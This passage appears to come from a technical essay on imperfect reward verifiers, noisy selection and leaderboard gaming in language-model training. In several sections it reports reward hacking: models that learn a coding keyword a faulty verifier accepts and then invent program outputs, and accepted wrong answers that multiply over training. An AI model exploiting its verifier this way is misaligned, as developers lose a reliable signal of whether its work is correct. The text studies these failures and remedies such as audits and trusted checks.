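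Meta's Llama-3.1-8B did much worse, collapsing when 30 percent of questions had flipped rewards, although J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gives a reason to be careful with the Qwen result: gains from noisy or even random rewards on Qwen2.5 have failed to carry over to Llama or to OLMo, another open model family. Some Qwen models may have seen the test problems during training. Gupta and Joshi report that when a mathematics version of Qwen2.5 received the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest 54.6 percent of the time, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama. That version also gained 21.4 points from training on random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. Lv and colleagues' model stopped learning when the rewards became uninformative, so memorization alone can't account for its improvement. Even so,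 the 40 percent figure is poor evidence of how much noise other models can tolerate.

### Flipping a group or a single answer

J can also leave out something important when the errors are purely random. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models on 374 short Python problems and evaluated them on 90 others. They reversed the results for whole groups of answers in some runs, and for single answers or single tests in others. They drew new errors each time a problem came up.

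If all the rewards in a group flip together with probability p, a flip reverses the sign of every advantage. The average advantage is therefore (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p times its clean value. The factor 1 − 2p equals J, because both error rates are p. The average update points in the right direction as long as p is below one half.

With Qwen3 8B, the final average reward stayed within 1 point of the clean run at noise rates up to 20 percent, fell by about 2 points at 30 percent, and dropped substantially from 40 percent onward. The paper's title slightly overstates the result, because the 95 percent interval at 20 percent noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. Ten percent noise on single answers or single tests did more damage than the same rate on whole groups, although J was 0.8 in both cases. It lowered the best score by 3.0 to 4.6 points across two models. These comparisons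 used only one or two runs per setting.

Groups in which every answer is wrong may explain much of the difference. A perfect verifier gives every answer in such a group a reward of 0, so there is no update. If all the rewards flip to 1 together, there is still no update. But if only one of eight rewards flips, that answer gets an advantage of 2.65 and the others get −0.38, so training reinforces a wrong answer chosen by chance. With a flip rate of 10 percent per answer, at least one reward flips in 57 percent of these groups. The extra updates have no consistent direction, but they make learning less stable.

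### Errors that a model can trigger

In all of these experiments, the model could do nothing to make a reward error more likely. Egashira and colleagues removed that restriction. They had models add and subtract a series of decimal numbers, a task where a program can check every answer exactly. They then planted errors in the verifier and trained two models for 500 steps each. Qwen3-1.7B-Base started at 20.6 percent accuracy and OLMo3-7B at 16.2 percent.

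| Verifier | Qwen accuracy | OLMo accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer with a polite opening word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer with a coding-related keyword | 0.6% | 2.0% |

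Both models learned to avoid the rejected format, with little downside. When the verifier accepted approximate answers, its false-positive rate reached nearly 1 by about step 50. Almost every answer then earned the same reward, so there was little left to learn from and accuracy stopped improving.

The two keywords had very different effects because the model answered differently after each one. After the polite opening, it mostly did the arithmetic as before, but after the coding keyword, it wrote something that looked like a program and then made up the number the program was supposed to print. Training rewarded the whole response, including the invented result. Egashira and colleagues saw the same pattern with three random seeds and with a 32-billion-parameter model.

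To measure this difference, they define the conditional advantage of a trigger t. They score the answers with the perfect verifier, compute each answer's true advantage A*, and average it over the answers that contain the trigger:

C(t) = average of A* over answers containing t

A positive C(t) means that answers with the trigger are usually better than average. The other important quantity is how often the model produces the trigger before training. Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 60 three-word phrases, each of which appeared in 5 to 15 percent of the original model's answers. Four of them illustrate the results:

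| Answers with the phrase before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases that are correlated with good answers spread during training and lead to a plateau. Those correlated with bad answers cause a collapse if they are common enough at the start, but otherwise tend to die out as the model learns to solve the problems. Two phrases with almost the same conditional advantage can therefore produce accuracies as different as 89 and 2 percent.

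### Why the error rate is a poor guide

The verifier behind the 2 percent result looked quite good before training. It accepted every right answer and rejected every wrong answer that didn't contain the phrase, so its false-positive rate was about 13 percent and its J was about 0.87. A verifier that accepts half of all wrong answers at random has a J of only 0.5, yet training with it lowered the models' scores by just 3 to 6 points.

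The opposite can happen with false negatives. In another test, the verifier rejected every answer in English, so FN started close to 1 and J close to 0. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. OLMo filled its answers with repetitive text that the language detector misclassified. Both learned more slowly than with a perfect verifier, but neither collapsed. In each case, J changed during training because the model changed which errors occurred.

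Whether a model can reach the trigger matters as much as what the trigger does. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never produced the coding keyword during training, so the verifier that ruined the other two models did not harm it. Composer could reach its trigger, an invalid tool call, because any model that calls tools can make one. Some triggers are hard to hit even when a model comes close. When the verifier accepted wrong answers only if their length fell within a certain range, the false-positive rate usually stayed below 30 percent and the errors only delayed training.

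Egashira and colleagues also tested a keyword in coding tasks that got wrong answers accepted only some of the time. When it worked half the time, the models did not exploit it, and training was almost as good as with a perfect verifier. When it worked 80 percent of the time, the Qwen run began to collapse but started to recover after about step 100.

Arithmetic can explain this. Suppose that answers in the style of the trigger are right 5 percent of the time. If the trigger always works, these answers earn an average reward of 1, and ordinary answers can never earn more. If it works half the time, they earn 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525. Ordinary answers then earn more once over 52.5 percent of them are right, which is easy for a model on its way to 85 or 90 percent. If the trigger works 80 percent of the time, that threshold rises to 81 percent, so any recovery comes later. Gupta and Joshi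 instead attribute the result to a low conditional advantage. But C(t) uses true correctness, so it does not depend on how often the verifier rewards the trigger.

A smaller verifier error can be worse than a larger one. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of accepted wrong answers by allowing approximate answers on only one side of the correct number, but accuracy fell further than when they allowed both sides, especially for OLMo. The one-sided verifier favored consistent overestimates or underestimates.

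These errors were planted in an arithmetic task, and real verifiers can have several faults at once. Gupta and Joshi describe natural cases of both kinds. In one experiment with language-model judges, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted. In another, incomplete unit tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points while accuracy on complete tests rose by 0.20. However, the share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 steps, so a model will not necessarily learn to exploit false positives. Developers have to measure the errors on the model's own answers, and keep measuring as those answers change.

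### Defects that appear after the check

Suppose a program passes its tests today but always fails six months later because its design is fragile. Accepting it today is then a systematic false positive, and training will favor fragile programs if they pass the tests more easily than sound ones.

Repeating a check helps only if the errors are independent. If a verifier has FP = 0.2 and FN = 0.3, a majority vote over five independent checks lowers FP to 0.06 and FN to 0.16, which raises J from 0.5 to 0.78. Repetition doesn't help with the fragile program, because it passes every check. Using different judges may not help much either if they share a blind spot. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Kohli in which the errors of nine leading language-model judges overlapped so much that the panel was equivalent to about two independent votes.

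Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove a general version of this limit. If the verifier gives the same verdicts whether every accepted program is sound or a third of them will fail later, the training record is also the same in both cases, including the answers, rewards and updates. No monitoring program that relies on this record can tell the two cases apart. Nor can any method guarantee that it will reduce the bad programs without also reducing the good ones, because it has no information about which are which.

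The proof assumes that the verifier is the only source of information about correctness. More runs of the same test would not add the missing information, but a reviewer could by recognizing a fragile design on the first day. Defects that appear late may therefore still be detectable early.

Moya and colleagues also show how the share of bad answers can grow during training. They define a hack as a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. When a sample contains more hacks, they get more weight in the next update, which can produce still more of them. In a simulated choice problem where hacks made up half of accepted answers at the start, true accuracy fell throughout training. When they made up 30 percent, true accuracy rose and then fell, and at 10 percent it rose along with the reward. An early rise in true accuracy therefore does not guarantee that it will keep rising.

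### Correction, appeals and audits

Most remedies address only some of these errors, and they need different kinds of extra information.

| Remedy | Extra information | What it can improve | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient correction | Estimated error rates | Learning under random errors | False positives the model can trigger |
| Appeals | A second verifier for rejected answers | False negatives | Every existing false positive |
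| Occasional trusted checks | A reliable verifier on some training steps | Plateaus and, if frequent, collapse | The habit of producing the trigger |
| Audits | Reliable judgments on some accepted answers | False positives, including systematic ones | False negatives and anything the auditor misses |

Gradient correction compensates for random errors on average. In its simplest form, it replaces the reward r with (r − FP)/J, where FP is the share of wrong answers that are rewarded, FN is the share of right answers that are not, and J = 1 − FP − FN. With FP = 0.2 and FN = 0.3, a reward of 1 becomes 1.6 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.4. A right answer then earns 0.7 × 1.6 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 1 on average, and a wrong one earns 0.2 × 1.6 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0. The correction also makes rewards vary more, because the two possible rewards are 1/J apart instead of 1. That gap is 2 in this example and would be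 10 at J = 0.1.

Cai and colleagues developed this kind of correction for RLVR in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025). They apply it after GRPO has normalized the rewards, since normalization would otherwise cancel it. Egashira and colleagues describe the correction as effectively a change in the learning rate. If so, it can recover training speed lost to noise, but it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones that the model has learned to make look acceptable.

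Another version by Cai and colleagues needs only the false-negative rate. They estimate it during training by sending about 10 percent of rejected answers to a small second verifier. Suppose the main verifier accepts 700 answers, all of them right, and rejects 1,000. If the second verifier checks 100 of the rejected answers and finds that 30 are right, about 300 of the 1,000 are probably right. The estimated false-negative rate is 300/(700 + 300) = 0.3.

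Gupta and Joshi report that this version scored 31.2, compared with 20.4 without correction, when the main verifier rejected right answers in certain formats. With real verifiers, it improved the score by 1.2 to 2.8 points. The method failed when the answer key contained the model's own typical mistakes. It still failed with the true error rates, because the errors in the key depended on the question. Researchers have not tested the method against false positives that a model can trigger.

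The second verifier can also overturn individual rejections, which is worthwhile when the main verifier is too strict. Xu and colleagues audited 226,000 rejected answers and found that 38.5 percent were correct. Their system, TinyV, uses a small language model to recheck rejected answers. This improved accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6 percent longer.

Because only rejected answers are appealed, this process can add false positives but cannot remove them. If we start again with FP = 0.2 and FN = 0.3, and the second verifier accepts 80 percent of the right answers it receives and 10 percent of the wrong ones, FN falls to 0.06 but FP rises to 0.28. J improves from 0.5 to 0.66, which is useful if the new errors are random. If the model can learn to trigger them, the appeals process has added a loophole that the original verifier did not have.

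Trusted checks can limit the damage from triggers. When Egashira and colleagues used the perfect verifier on one training step in ten, learning was delayed instead of plateauing. They had to use it on every second step to prevent the coding keyword from causing a collapse. In most cases, the model kept producing the trigger but learned to give right answers along with it. This works while the perfect verifier is in use, but the trigger is still there if training later returns to the faulty verifier alone.

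Audits focus on accepted answers, where the false positives are. Moya and colleagues use them to add a correction to each update. They find the direction of change that would make the audited hacks more common and push the model the other way, leaving out any part of the push that would change the overall acceptance rate. If the verifier never rejects a right answer, fewer hacks at the same acceptance rate means more right answers, because every accepted answer is either right or a hack.

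They tested this on Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, which had to replace a series of digits according to rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was correct only in those digits. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4 percent of the answers, but only 2.2 percent of the answers were right. Auditing every accepted answer raised the share of right answers to 97.2 percent, and auditing a random quarter raised it to 95.2 percent.

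A quarter of the audits gave almost the full benefit, which is encouraging, but the experiment included only one kind of hack, the model had practiced it beforehand, and the audits were always correct. A random sample will rarely include a hack that appears once in 10,000 answers, and a careless auditor may accept the same errors as the verifier.

The auditor has to recognize a defect that appears after six months early or wait for it to appear. A developer could follow a sample of accepted programs for the full six months, which would give much better evidence than running the tests again.

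## Choosing the best of many noisy scores

Random errors in scores can mislead a developer even when no model learns to exploit them, because the highest score among many candidates usually reflects luck as well as quality.

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. Suppose an analyst estimates the value of three projects that are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate is unbiased, with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates still averages 0.85, so the project the analyst picks will, on average, be worth 0.85 less than its estimate.

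The disappointment shrinks when the candidates' true values differ more, because the analyst then picks the best one more often. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best project 73 percent of the time and overestimates the chosen project by 0.54 on average. If they are three apart, the figures are 98 percent and 0.07. The original article gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007. The disappointment therefore shrinks more slowly than early readers would have thought.

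### How lucky the winner is

If N scores have normal errors with standard deviation σ, the expected value of the largest error is at most σ√(2 ln N). The proof is short:

1. For any positive t, exp(t × largest error) is no more than the sum of exp(t × error) over all N errors, since the sum includes the largest one.
2. For a normal error, exp(t × error) averages exp(t²σ²/2), so the sum averages N exp(t²σ²/2).
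3. The exponential curve bends upward, so exp(t × average largest error) is no more than the average of exp(t × largest error). Taking logarithms, the average largest error is at most (ln N)/t + tσ²/2.
4. Setting t = √(2 ln N)/σ makes this as small as possible and gives σ√(2 ln N).

Suppose a developer has 20 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, and each has a true accuracy of 60 percent. The developer tests each checkpoint on a separate set of 200 questions, so the standard error of each score is √(0.6 × 0.4/200), or about 3.5 points. The largest of 20 normal errors averages 1.87 standard errors, so the highest score will average about 66.5 percent, which is 6.5 points too high. The upper bound on this average error, √(2 ln 20) standard errors, is about 8.5 points.

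All the checkpoints are equally good, so choosing this winner is harmful only if the developer believes its score. If the current model has a true accuracy of 64 percent, a developer who believes the winner's score will probably replace the current model with a worse one.

If all 20 checkpoints answered the same 200 questions, their scores would share some error, because an easy set of questions raises every score. The winner's lead would then usually be smaller, but all 20 scores could be too high.

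### More tries need a longer window

Investors have the same problem when they test trading strategies on past prices, a procedure known as backtesting. They often judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above that of a risk-free asset, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, work out how much price history an investor needs for a given number of tries:

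1. If a strategy has no skill, its annualized Sharpe ratio, measured over y years, is approximately normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√y.
2. The best of N independent strategies of this kind therefore has an expected Sharpe ratio of m/√y, where m is the expected maximum of N standard normal variables.
3. Setting m/√y equal to a target ratio R and solving for y gives the minimum backtest length.

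y = (m/R)² < 2 ln N / R²

For large N, they approximate m as

m ≈ 0.423 Z(1 − 1/N) + 0.577 Z(1 − 1/(2.718N))

where Z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. For N = 45, m is 2.24, and for R = 1 this gives y = 5. An investor who has five years of data and tries 45 worthless strategies should therefore expect the best to have a Sharpe ratio of 1. With two years of data, seven tries are enough. Bailey and colleagues describe the minimum length as necessary but not sufficient, since a longer backtest can still mislead.

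They also generated 1,000 daily prices at random, about four years' worth, and searched for the best trading strategy among 8,800 combinations of the day of the month to trade, the holding period, the loss at which to sell and the direction of the bet. The best had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A standard test, which treated it as the only strategy tried, put the probability that its true ratio was below zero at less than 1 percent. But the best of about 100 independent tries would have a ratio of roughly 1.27 on average. The 8,800 combinations did no better than about 100 independent tries probably because neighboring combinations make many of the same trades.

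In these examples, selection neither helps nor hurts, because the chosen strategy earns zero like all the others. Selection becomes harmful if good results tend to reverse. Bailey and colleagues simulated performance that drifted back toward a long-run level, losing half of any deviation in about 138 observations. The strategies that looked best in the first half of the data tended to do worst in the second. A sales agent could produce the same pattern by persuading customers to place next month's orders early.

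For AI tests, the window may be a number of questions rather than a number of years. The table applies the same reasoning to candidates with a true accuracy of 60 percent, using the normal approximation. The last column gives the number of questions each candidate must answer to reduce the winner's expected excess to 1 point.

| Equal candidates | Expected excess with 200 questions | Upper bound | Questions each for a 1-point excess |
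|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 points | 4.1 points | 760 |
| 5 | 4.0 points | 6.2 points | 3,200 |
| 20 | 6.5 points | 8.5 points | 8,400 |
| 100 | 8.7 points | 10.5 points | 15,100 |
| 1,000 | 11.2 points | 12.9 points | 25,200 |

The number of questions each candidate needs rises fastest with the first few extra candidates. Going from 20 candidates to 1,000 only triples that number, although the total number of answers rises by a factor of 150. A developer can usually pay for more questions, but an investor who needs 20 years of relevant prices may have no way to get them.

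### When extreme errors are common

These calculations assume normal errors, which rarely stray far from their average. With heavy-tailed errors, the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential curve as the error gets larger. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study how heavy-tailed errors affect RLHF. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

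RLHF usually penalizes the trained model for drifting from the original model. The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the trained model's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. Developers hope that a model that stays close to the original will keep giving answers that the reward model scores accurately.

With heavy-tailed errors, a model can stay close to the original model and still earn a very high reward. Suppose that the original model's answers earn a reward above t with probability 1/t³, and that training makes these answers more likely until they make up a fraction 10/t of the model's answers. The average reward then rises by about 10 or more, because each of these answers earns at least t. The KL divergence from the original model is about (10/t) × ln(10t²), which is 0.16 at t = 1,000 and 0.0003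 at t = 1,000,000. If rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average by 10 requires a KL divergence of at least 50.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if rewards are heavy-tailed, some model achieves an arbitrarily high reward with an arbitrarily small divergence from the original model. When true value is light-tailed, such a model is hardly better than the original, because the extra reward comes from errors. If errors and true value are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, loosening the penalty on divergence makes true value grow without limit. Kwa and colleagues don't prove that training will find the bad model in the heavy-tailed case. They think reward and divergence are more likely to grow together under an ordinary penalty, but they expect little real improvement if developers cap the divergence.

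Heavy tails also matter when simply choosing the top scorer. Suppose true value is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the score adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 1.73. If the error is normal, candidates that score 5 have an average true value of 1.25, and those that score 10 average 2.5. If the error instead follows a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has the same standard deviation but heavy tails, the averages fall to 0.83 and 0.41. The candidate with the higher score is then worse on average, because a score of 10 almost certainly comes from a huge error.

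Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling, to see which case applies in practice. They scored 30,000 random strings with each model, and another 16,000 texts written by a chat model with Starling. The rewards looked approximately normally distributed, except that Starling's results on random strings were ambiguous. A search for strings with extreme rewards also found little to exploit. Outputting the highest-scoring string 1 percent of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03 at a divergence of 13.

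This is mildly reassuring about those two models, but it is weaker evidence about their errors, since Kwa and colleagues measured rewards rather than errors and could search only a tiny part of the possible strings. Reward models can also fail without heavy tails. Gao and colleagues had earlier found that true quality eventually fell as optimization continued, which shouldn't happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors were not independent. In their example, the measurement is unbiased at every level of quality, but only mediocre answers have any error. Extreme scores then come only from mediocre answers, so selecting for them brings true quality back to average.

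El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the tail of the error determines whether over-optimizing a measure is useless or harmful. The tail's effect can also depend on how the error relates to true value. In one example from *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), large errors tend to occur where true value is low, and a lighter tail makes true value fall faster.

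Capping the reward removes the heavy tail, but a trading agent with capped rewards is penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a moderate one.

Developers also select among noisy scores when a model answers a single question. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers and returns the one with the highest reward. Its KL divergence from the original model is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.8 for 16 answers, according to a result cited in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026). The chance of finding a rare exploit depends on how often the original model produces it and how many answers are drawn. An exploit that occurs once in 1,000 answers has a 1.6 percent chance of appearing among 16 answers and a 63 percent chance among 1,000. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines a hacking threshold, the point beyond which stronger selection distorts the output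 without improving true reward. Averaging several reward models reduces this kind of hacking but does not eliminate it, according to evidence cited in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026).

### Private entries on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a website where people ask a question, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model converts the votes into scores, and a model that leads another by 100 points wins about 64 percent of the time when the two are compared. Companies have used high rankings to advertise their models.

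Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies had privately tested many versions before publishing one. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before its release of Llama 4, and 10 from Google, between January and March 2025. Meta had another 16 on the site's leaderboard for models that interpret images. According to the paper's conference abstract, the provider with 27 versions then published one model, which took second place.

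Singh and colleagues, several of whom work for the AI company Cohere, also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, the site's operator, correctly pointed out in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlapped. Each score had a standard error of about 11 points, so two equal models will differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. But a company that can publish the higher score still benefits, because the higher of two equal models' scores is about 6 points too high on average, and a few points can move a model several places on the leaderboard.

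The main disagreement was about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it and reported a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 versions, although a summary in the same paper gives a gain of about 100 points from 10. LMArena objected that the original simulation drew scores from a normal distribution with an arbitrary spread. In its own analysis, LMArena found a gain of about 11 points from 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

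A rough calculation supports LMArena's figure for identical versions. If a model wins half of its 3,000 comparisons, its score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical versions should score about 14 points too high. The best of 20 identical versions would gain 50 points by luck only if each had fewer than 200 votes. So most of the gain that Singh and colleagues simulated probably comes from real differences between versions. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note defending the site's method, argues that finding the best version is part of what a benchmark is for.

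That is reasonable if users want what the voters want, but it doesn't make the ranking fair. A company that enters its best of 27 versions may beat a company with better models that enters only one. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, objected that LMArena's first replies avoided this point. If companies can discard their weaker scores, the public also can't see how good their models usually are. LMArena answered that its policy, published in March 2024, let every company submit as many versions as the site had capacity for. Singh and colleagues found no private entries from academic laboratories, which suggests that some eligible groups didn't know about this option or couldn't use it.

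The site still allows private testing. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a privately tested model's score remains preliminary after release until enough new votes arrive. The new votes gradually reduce the effect of lucky votes from private testing. If 3,000 old votes put a score 11 points too high, adding 3,000 new ones halves the excess. Discarding the old votes would remove the excess immediately, but the score would then be based on half as many votes.

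### Why contests reward risk

When only first place counts, a contestant can gain by becoming less predictable. Suppose nine companies have models that reliably score 60. A tenth company tries a risky training method that produces a score of 70 half the time and 40 otherwise. Its average score falls to 55, but its chance of winning rises to one half. The risk is worth taking because finishing last is no worse than finishing second. Similarly, Pardo's car overtook near the deadline because a crash scored no worse than a missed exit.

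The gamble can be worthwhile for everyone if its result is permanent. A model that really scores 70 is a better model, and nobody has to use the failures. But a trading strategy's result is drawn again every year. Half of the years in which it scores 70 will be followed by a 40, so investors who picked it for its 70 will earn 55 on average.

Testing a checkpoint on fewer questions also makes its score noisier, which can make it more likely to rank first. If one of the 20 equal checkpoints answers only 50 questions while the rest answer 200, its standard error doubles to 6.9 points and its chance of coming first rises from 5 percent to about 19 percent. A leaderboard that ranks models by raw score therefore needs a minimum number of votes, and even then it will favor models that have only just reached the minimum.

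### Retesting or discounting the winner

The simplest remedy is to test the winner again on questions that played no part in the choice. In the checkpoint example, its expected score on 200 new questions is 60 percent, with a standard error of 3.5 points. This adds only 200 answers to the original 4,000. Retesting takes much longer when the window is measured in time. Bailey and colleagues describe two researchers, Leinweber and Sisk, who announced an investment strategy at a conference and promised to report its results six months later. The wait ensured that the strategy could not have been fitted to the prices used to test it.

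The second test works only if the developer accepts its result. Suppose the developer rejects any checkpoint that scores below 65 percent on its new questions and then tests the next one. Each checkpoint has about an 8 percent chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is about 80 percent. Bailey and colleagues likewise criticize holdout tests in finance for not accounting for the number of strategies tried.

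Shrinkage corrects the score without any new data. It moves each score toward the group average:

estimate = average + (score − average) × τ²/(τ² + σ²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the candidates' true values and σ is the standard error of a score. If the checkpoints' true accuracies vary around 60 percent with a standard deviation of 2 points, and σ is 3.5 points, the fraction is about one quarter. The expected top score is 67.5 percent, and shrinking it toward the mean gives an expected true accuracy of 61.9 percent. Picking the top-scoring checkpoint therefore improves expected true accuracy by about 2 points, although its expected score is 7.5 points above the mean.

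Shrinkage can also change which checkpoint is the better choice. If one checkpoint scores 66 percent on 200 questions and another scores 64 percent on 2,000, the shrunken estimates are 61.5 and 63.1, so the second is the better choice. When every candidate has the same standard error, all leads shrink by the same fraction and the order stays the same.

τ is hard to estimate. A developer can subtract σ² from the variance of the scores, but the resulting estimate is very rough when there are only a few candidates. The formula also assumes normal distributions, so it discounts a real breakthrough as heavily as a lucky score. More elaborate versions are designed to handle such problems. Mudd (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, reports that one of them reduced bias more than existing methods in simulations and in experiments at Meta, even when its assumptions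 were substantially wrong.

### Repeated seeds and reused tests

Training also adds noise, because the same recipe can produce better or worse models depending on the random seed, which determines things like the order of the training data. Suppose results vary from seed to seed with a standard deviation of 3 points, and a developer tries 10 equally good recipes once each. On average, the best will look 4.6 points better than it is, even if the test is perfect. Averaging four seeds per recipe cuts this to 2.3 points but requires four times as much training.

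Whether the extra runs are worthwhile depends on the developer's goal. A lucky seed helps a developer who only wants one good model, because the model's weights retain the gain. It doesn't show that the recipe is better, since the next person to use the recipe will get a different seed.

Reusing a test can inflate scores more than trying many candidates once, because each score also helps the developer design the next candidate. If a model guesses at random on a test of 200 yes-or-no questions, the best of 100 sets of answers will score about 59 percent. But someone who sees only the 100 total scores, and not which answers were correct, can reverse all the answers in every set that scored below half, then answer each question by majority vote across the sets. The result will score about 71 percent on that test, but still only 50 percent on new questions.

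A test's operator can limit the damage by restricting the number of attempts or by announcing a new score only if it beats the previous best by, say, 3 points. The second rule hides most of the information that the majority-vote trick needs. It also hides real improvements of 1 or 2 points, which developers may need to see to make progress.

Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena publish every score permanently and limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. The best of three scores has an expected excess of 0.85 standard errors, compared with about 2 for the best of 27. But a company could still test many versions under this limit if it can enter three new ones every month. Permanent publication would at least show how many versions each company had tried, though it would also expose unfinished models and might discourage companies from testing them.

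### Stopping while the results come in

A developer who checks a test as it runs can stop when chance happens to favor one model. Suppose two models are equally good, and the developer declares a winner as soon as the difference reaches the usual 5 percent significance level. With one check at the end, the chance of a false result is 5 percent. With five evenly spaced checks it is 14 percent, and with 20 it is 25 percent. If the test can continue forever, a false result is eventually certain.

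Fixing the number of observations in advance solves this, but the developer then can't stop early when one model is obviously better. Another option is to check the results five times and test at the 1 percent level each time, which keeps the total risk of a false positive below 5 percent but makes real differences harder to detect.

Some stopping rules remain valid however often the developer checks the results. In one such rule, the developer starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets 20 percent of the current stake on the new model before each vote. The stake grows by 20 percent if the new model wins and shrinks by 20 percent if it loses. If the models are equally good, the average stake stays at 1, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The developer can therefore check after every vote and declare the new model better when the stake reaches 20.

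If the new model really wins 60 percent of votes, this takes about 150 votes on average, although some tests run much longer. If it wins only 55 percent, betting 20 percent of the stake on each vote tends to leave the stake flat or shrinking slowly, and the test may never finish. Betting 10 percent instead would finish the test in about 600 votes.

A developer comparing 20 new models with the old one needs a stricter threshold, because any of them could pass by chance. Raising the threshold from 20 to 400 keeps the chance of even one false winner at or below 5 percent, and roughly doubles the number of votes needed. Even with a valid stopping rule, the final score tends to overstate how much better the new model is, because the test tends to stop when the measured lead is larger than the true one. The developer needs new data to estimate the true lead.

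Arena's policy makes a similar distinction between public and private tests. Once Arena starts testing a public model, nobody can stop the test and Arena will publish the score, but a company can withdraw an unreleased model before its test is complete.

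## How long a test must run to catch late and rare failures

A test that runs to its planned end can still finish before the first failure. If a system fails with probability p in each period, and the periods are independent, the chance of a clean record over T periods is

(1 − p)^T

Suppose a trading strategy has a 99 percent chance of earning 1 unit each month and a 1 percent chance of losing 200. On average it makes 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 200 = −1.01 units a month. But 89 percent of one-year tests and 30 percent of ten-year tests contain no loss. For a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one loss, the test has to run for 299 months, or almost 25 years.

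| Failure probability per period | Clean record over 12 periods | Clean record over 120 periods | Periods for a 95% chance of seeing a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 0.0003% | 29 |
| 1% | 89% | 30% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98.8% | 88.7% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 98.8% | 29,956 |

The last column is close to 3/p. Conversely, after T periods without a failure, a tester can be 95 percent confident only that the failure probability per period is below about 3/T. Twelve months without a loss are therefore compatible with an average of one loss every four or five months.

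A test may include a loss and still show a profit. With exactly one loss in 299 months, the strategy is 98 ahead, and about 20 percent of tests this long end in profit. A tester who looks only at average profit would need about 1,570 months to find that average two standard errors below zero.

Running 299 copies for one month each gives the same 95 percent chance of catching a failure as running one copy for 299 months, as long as the copies fail independently and a failure is as likely in the first month as in any other. If a market crash would ruin every copy on the same day, running 299 copies is no more likely to reveal that failure than running one. And if the failure can't happen until the second year, no number of one-month tests will find it.

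### How an unskilled manager fakes a record

Fund managers can build such a strategy on purpose. *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010) proves that unskilled managers can capture a sizable part of the fees intended for skilled ones. An earlier working paper, *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007), sets out the method in detail.

Suppose a skilled manager beats safe bonds by 10 percent every year. An unskilled manager, the mimic, has $100 million in bonds and wants the same record:

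1. He sells options that each pay the buyer $1 if a stock index falls below a certain level by a certain day, and nothing otherwise.
2. He chooses the level so that each option sells for about 9.1 cents.
3. He sells 110 million of them for $10 million. The fund now holds $110 million, exactly enough to pay every buyer.
4. If the index stays above the level, he keeps the $10 million and reports an excess return of 10 percent. If it doesn't, the buyers take the whole fund.

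Under Foster and Young's assumptions about prices, the manager can always find an option whose chance of paying out is no higher than its price implies. The fund therefore has at least a 1/1.1, or 91 percent, chance of surviving the year. On average he has added nothing, since 0.91 × $110 million is about $100 million. If he repeats the trade every year, he has a 38.6 percent chance of a perfect ten-year record, so about 386 out of 1,000 such mimics would have one.

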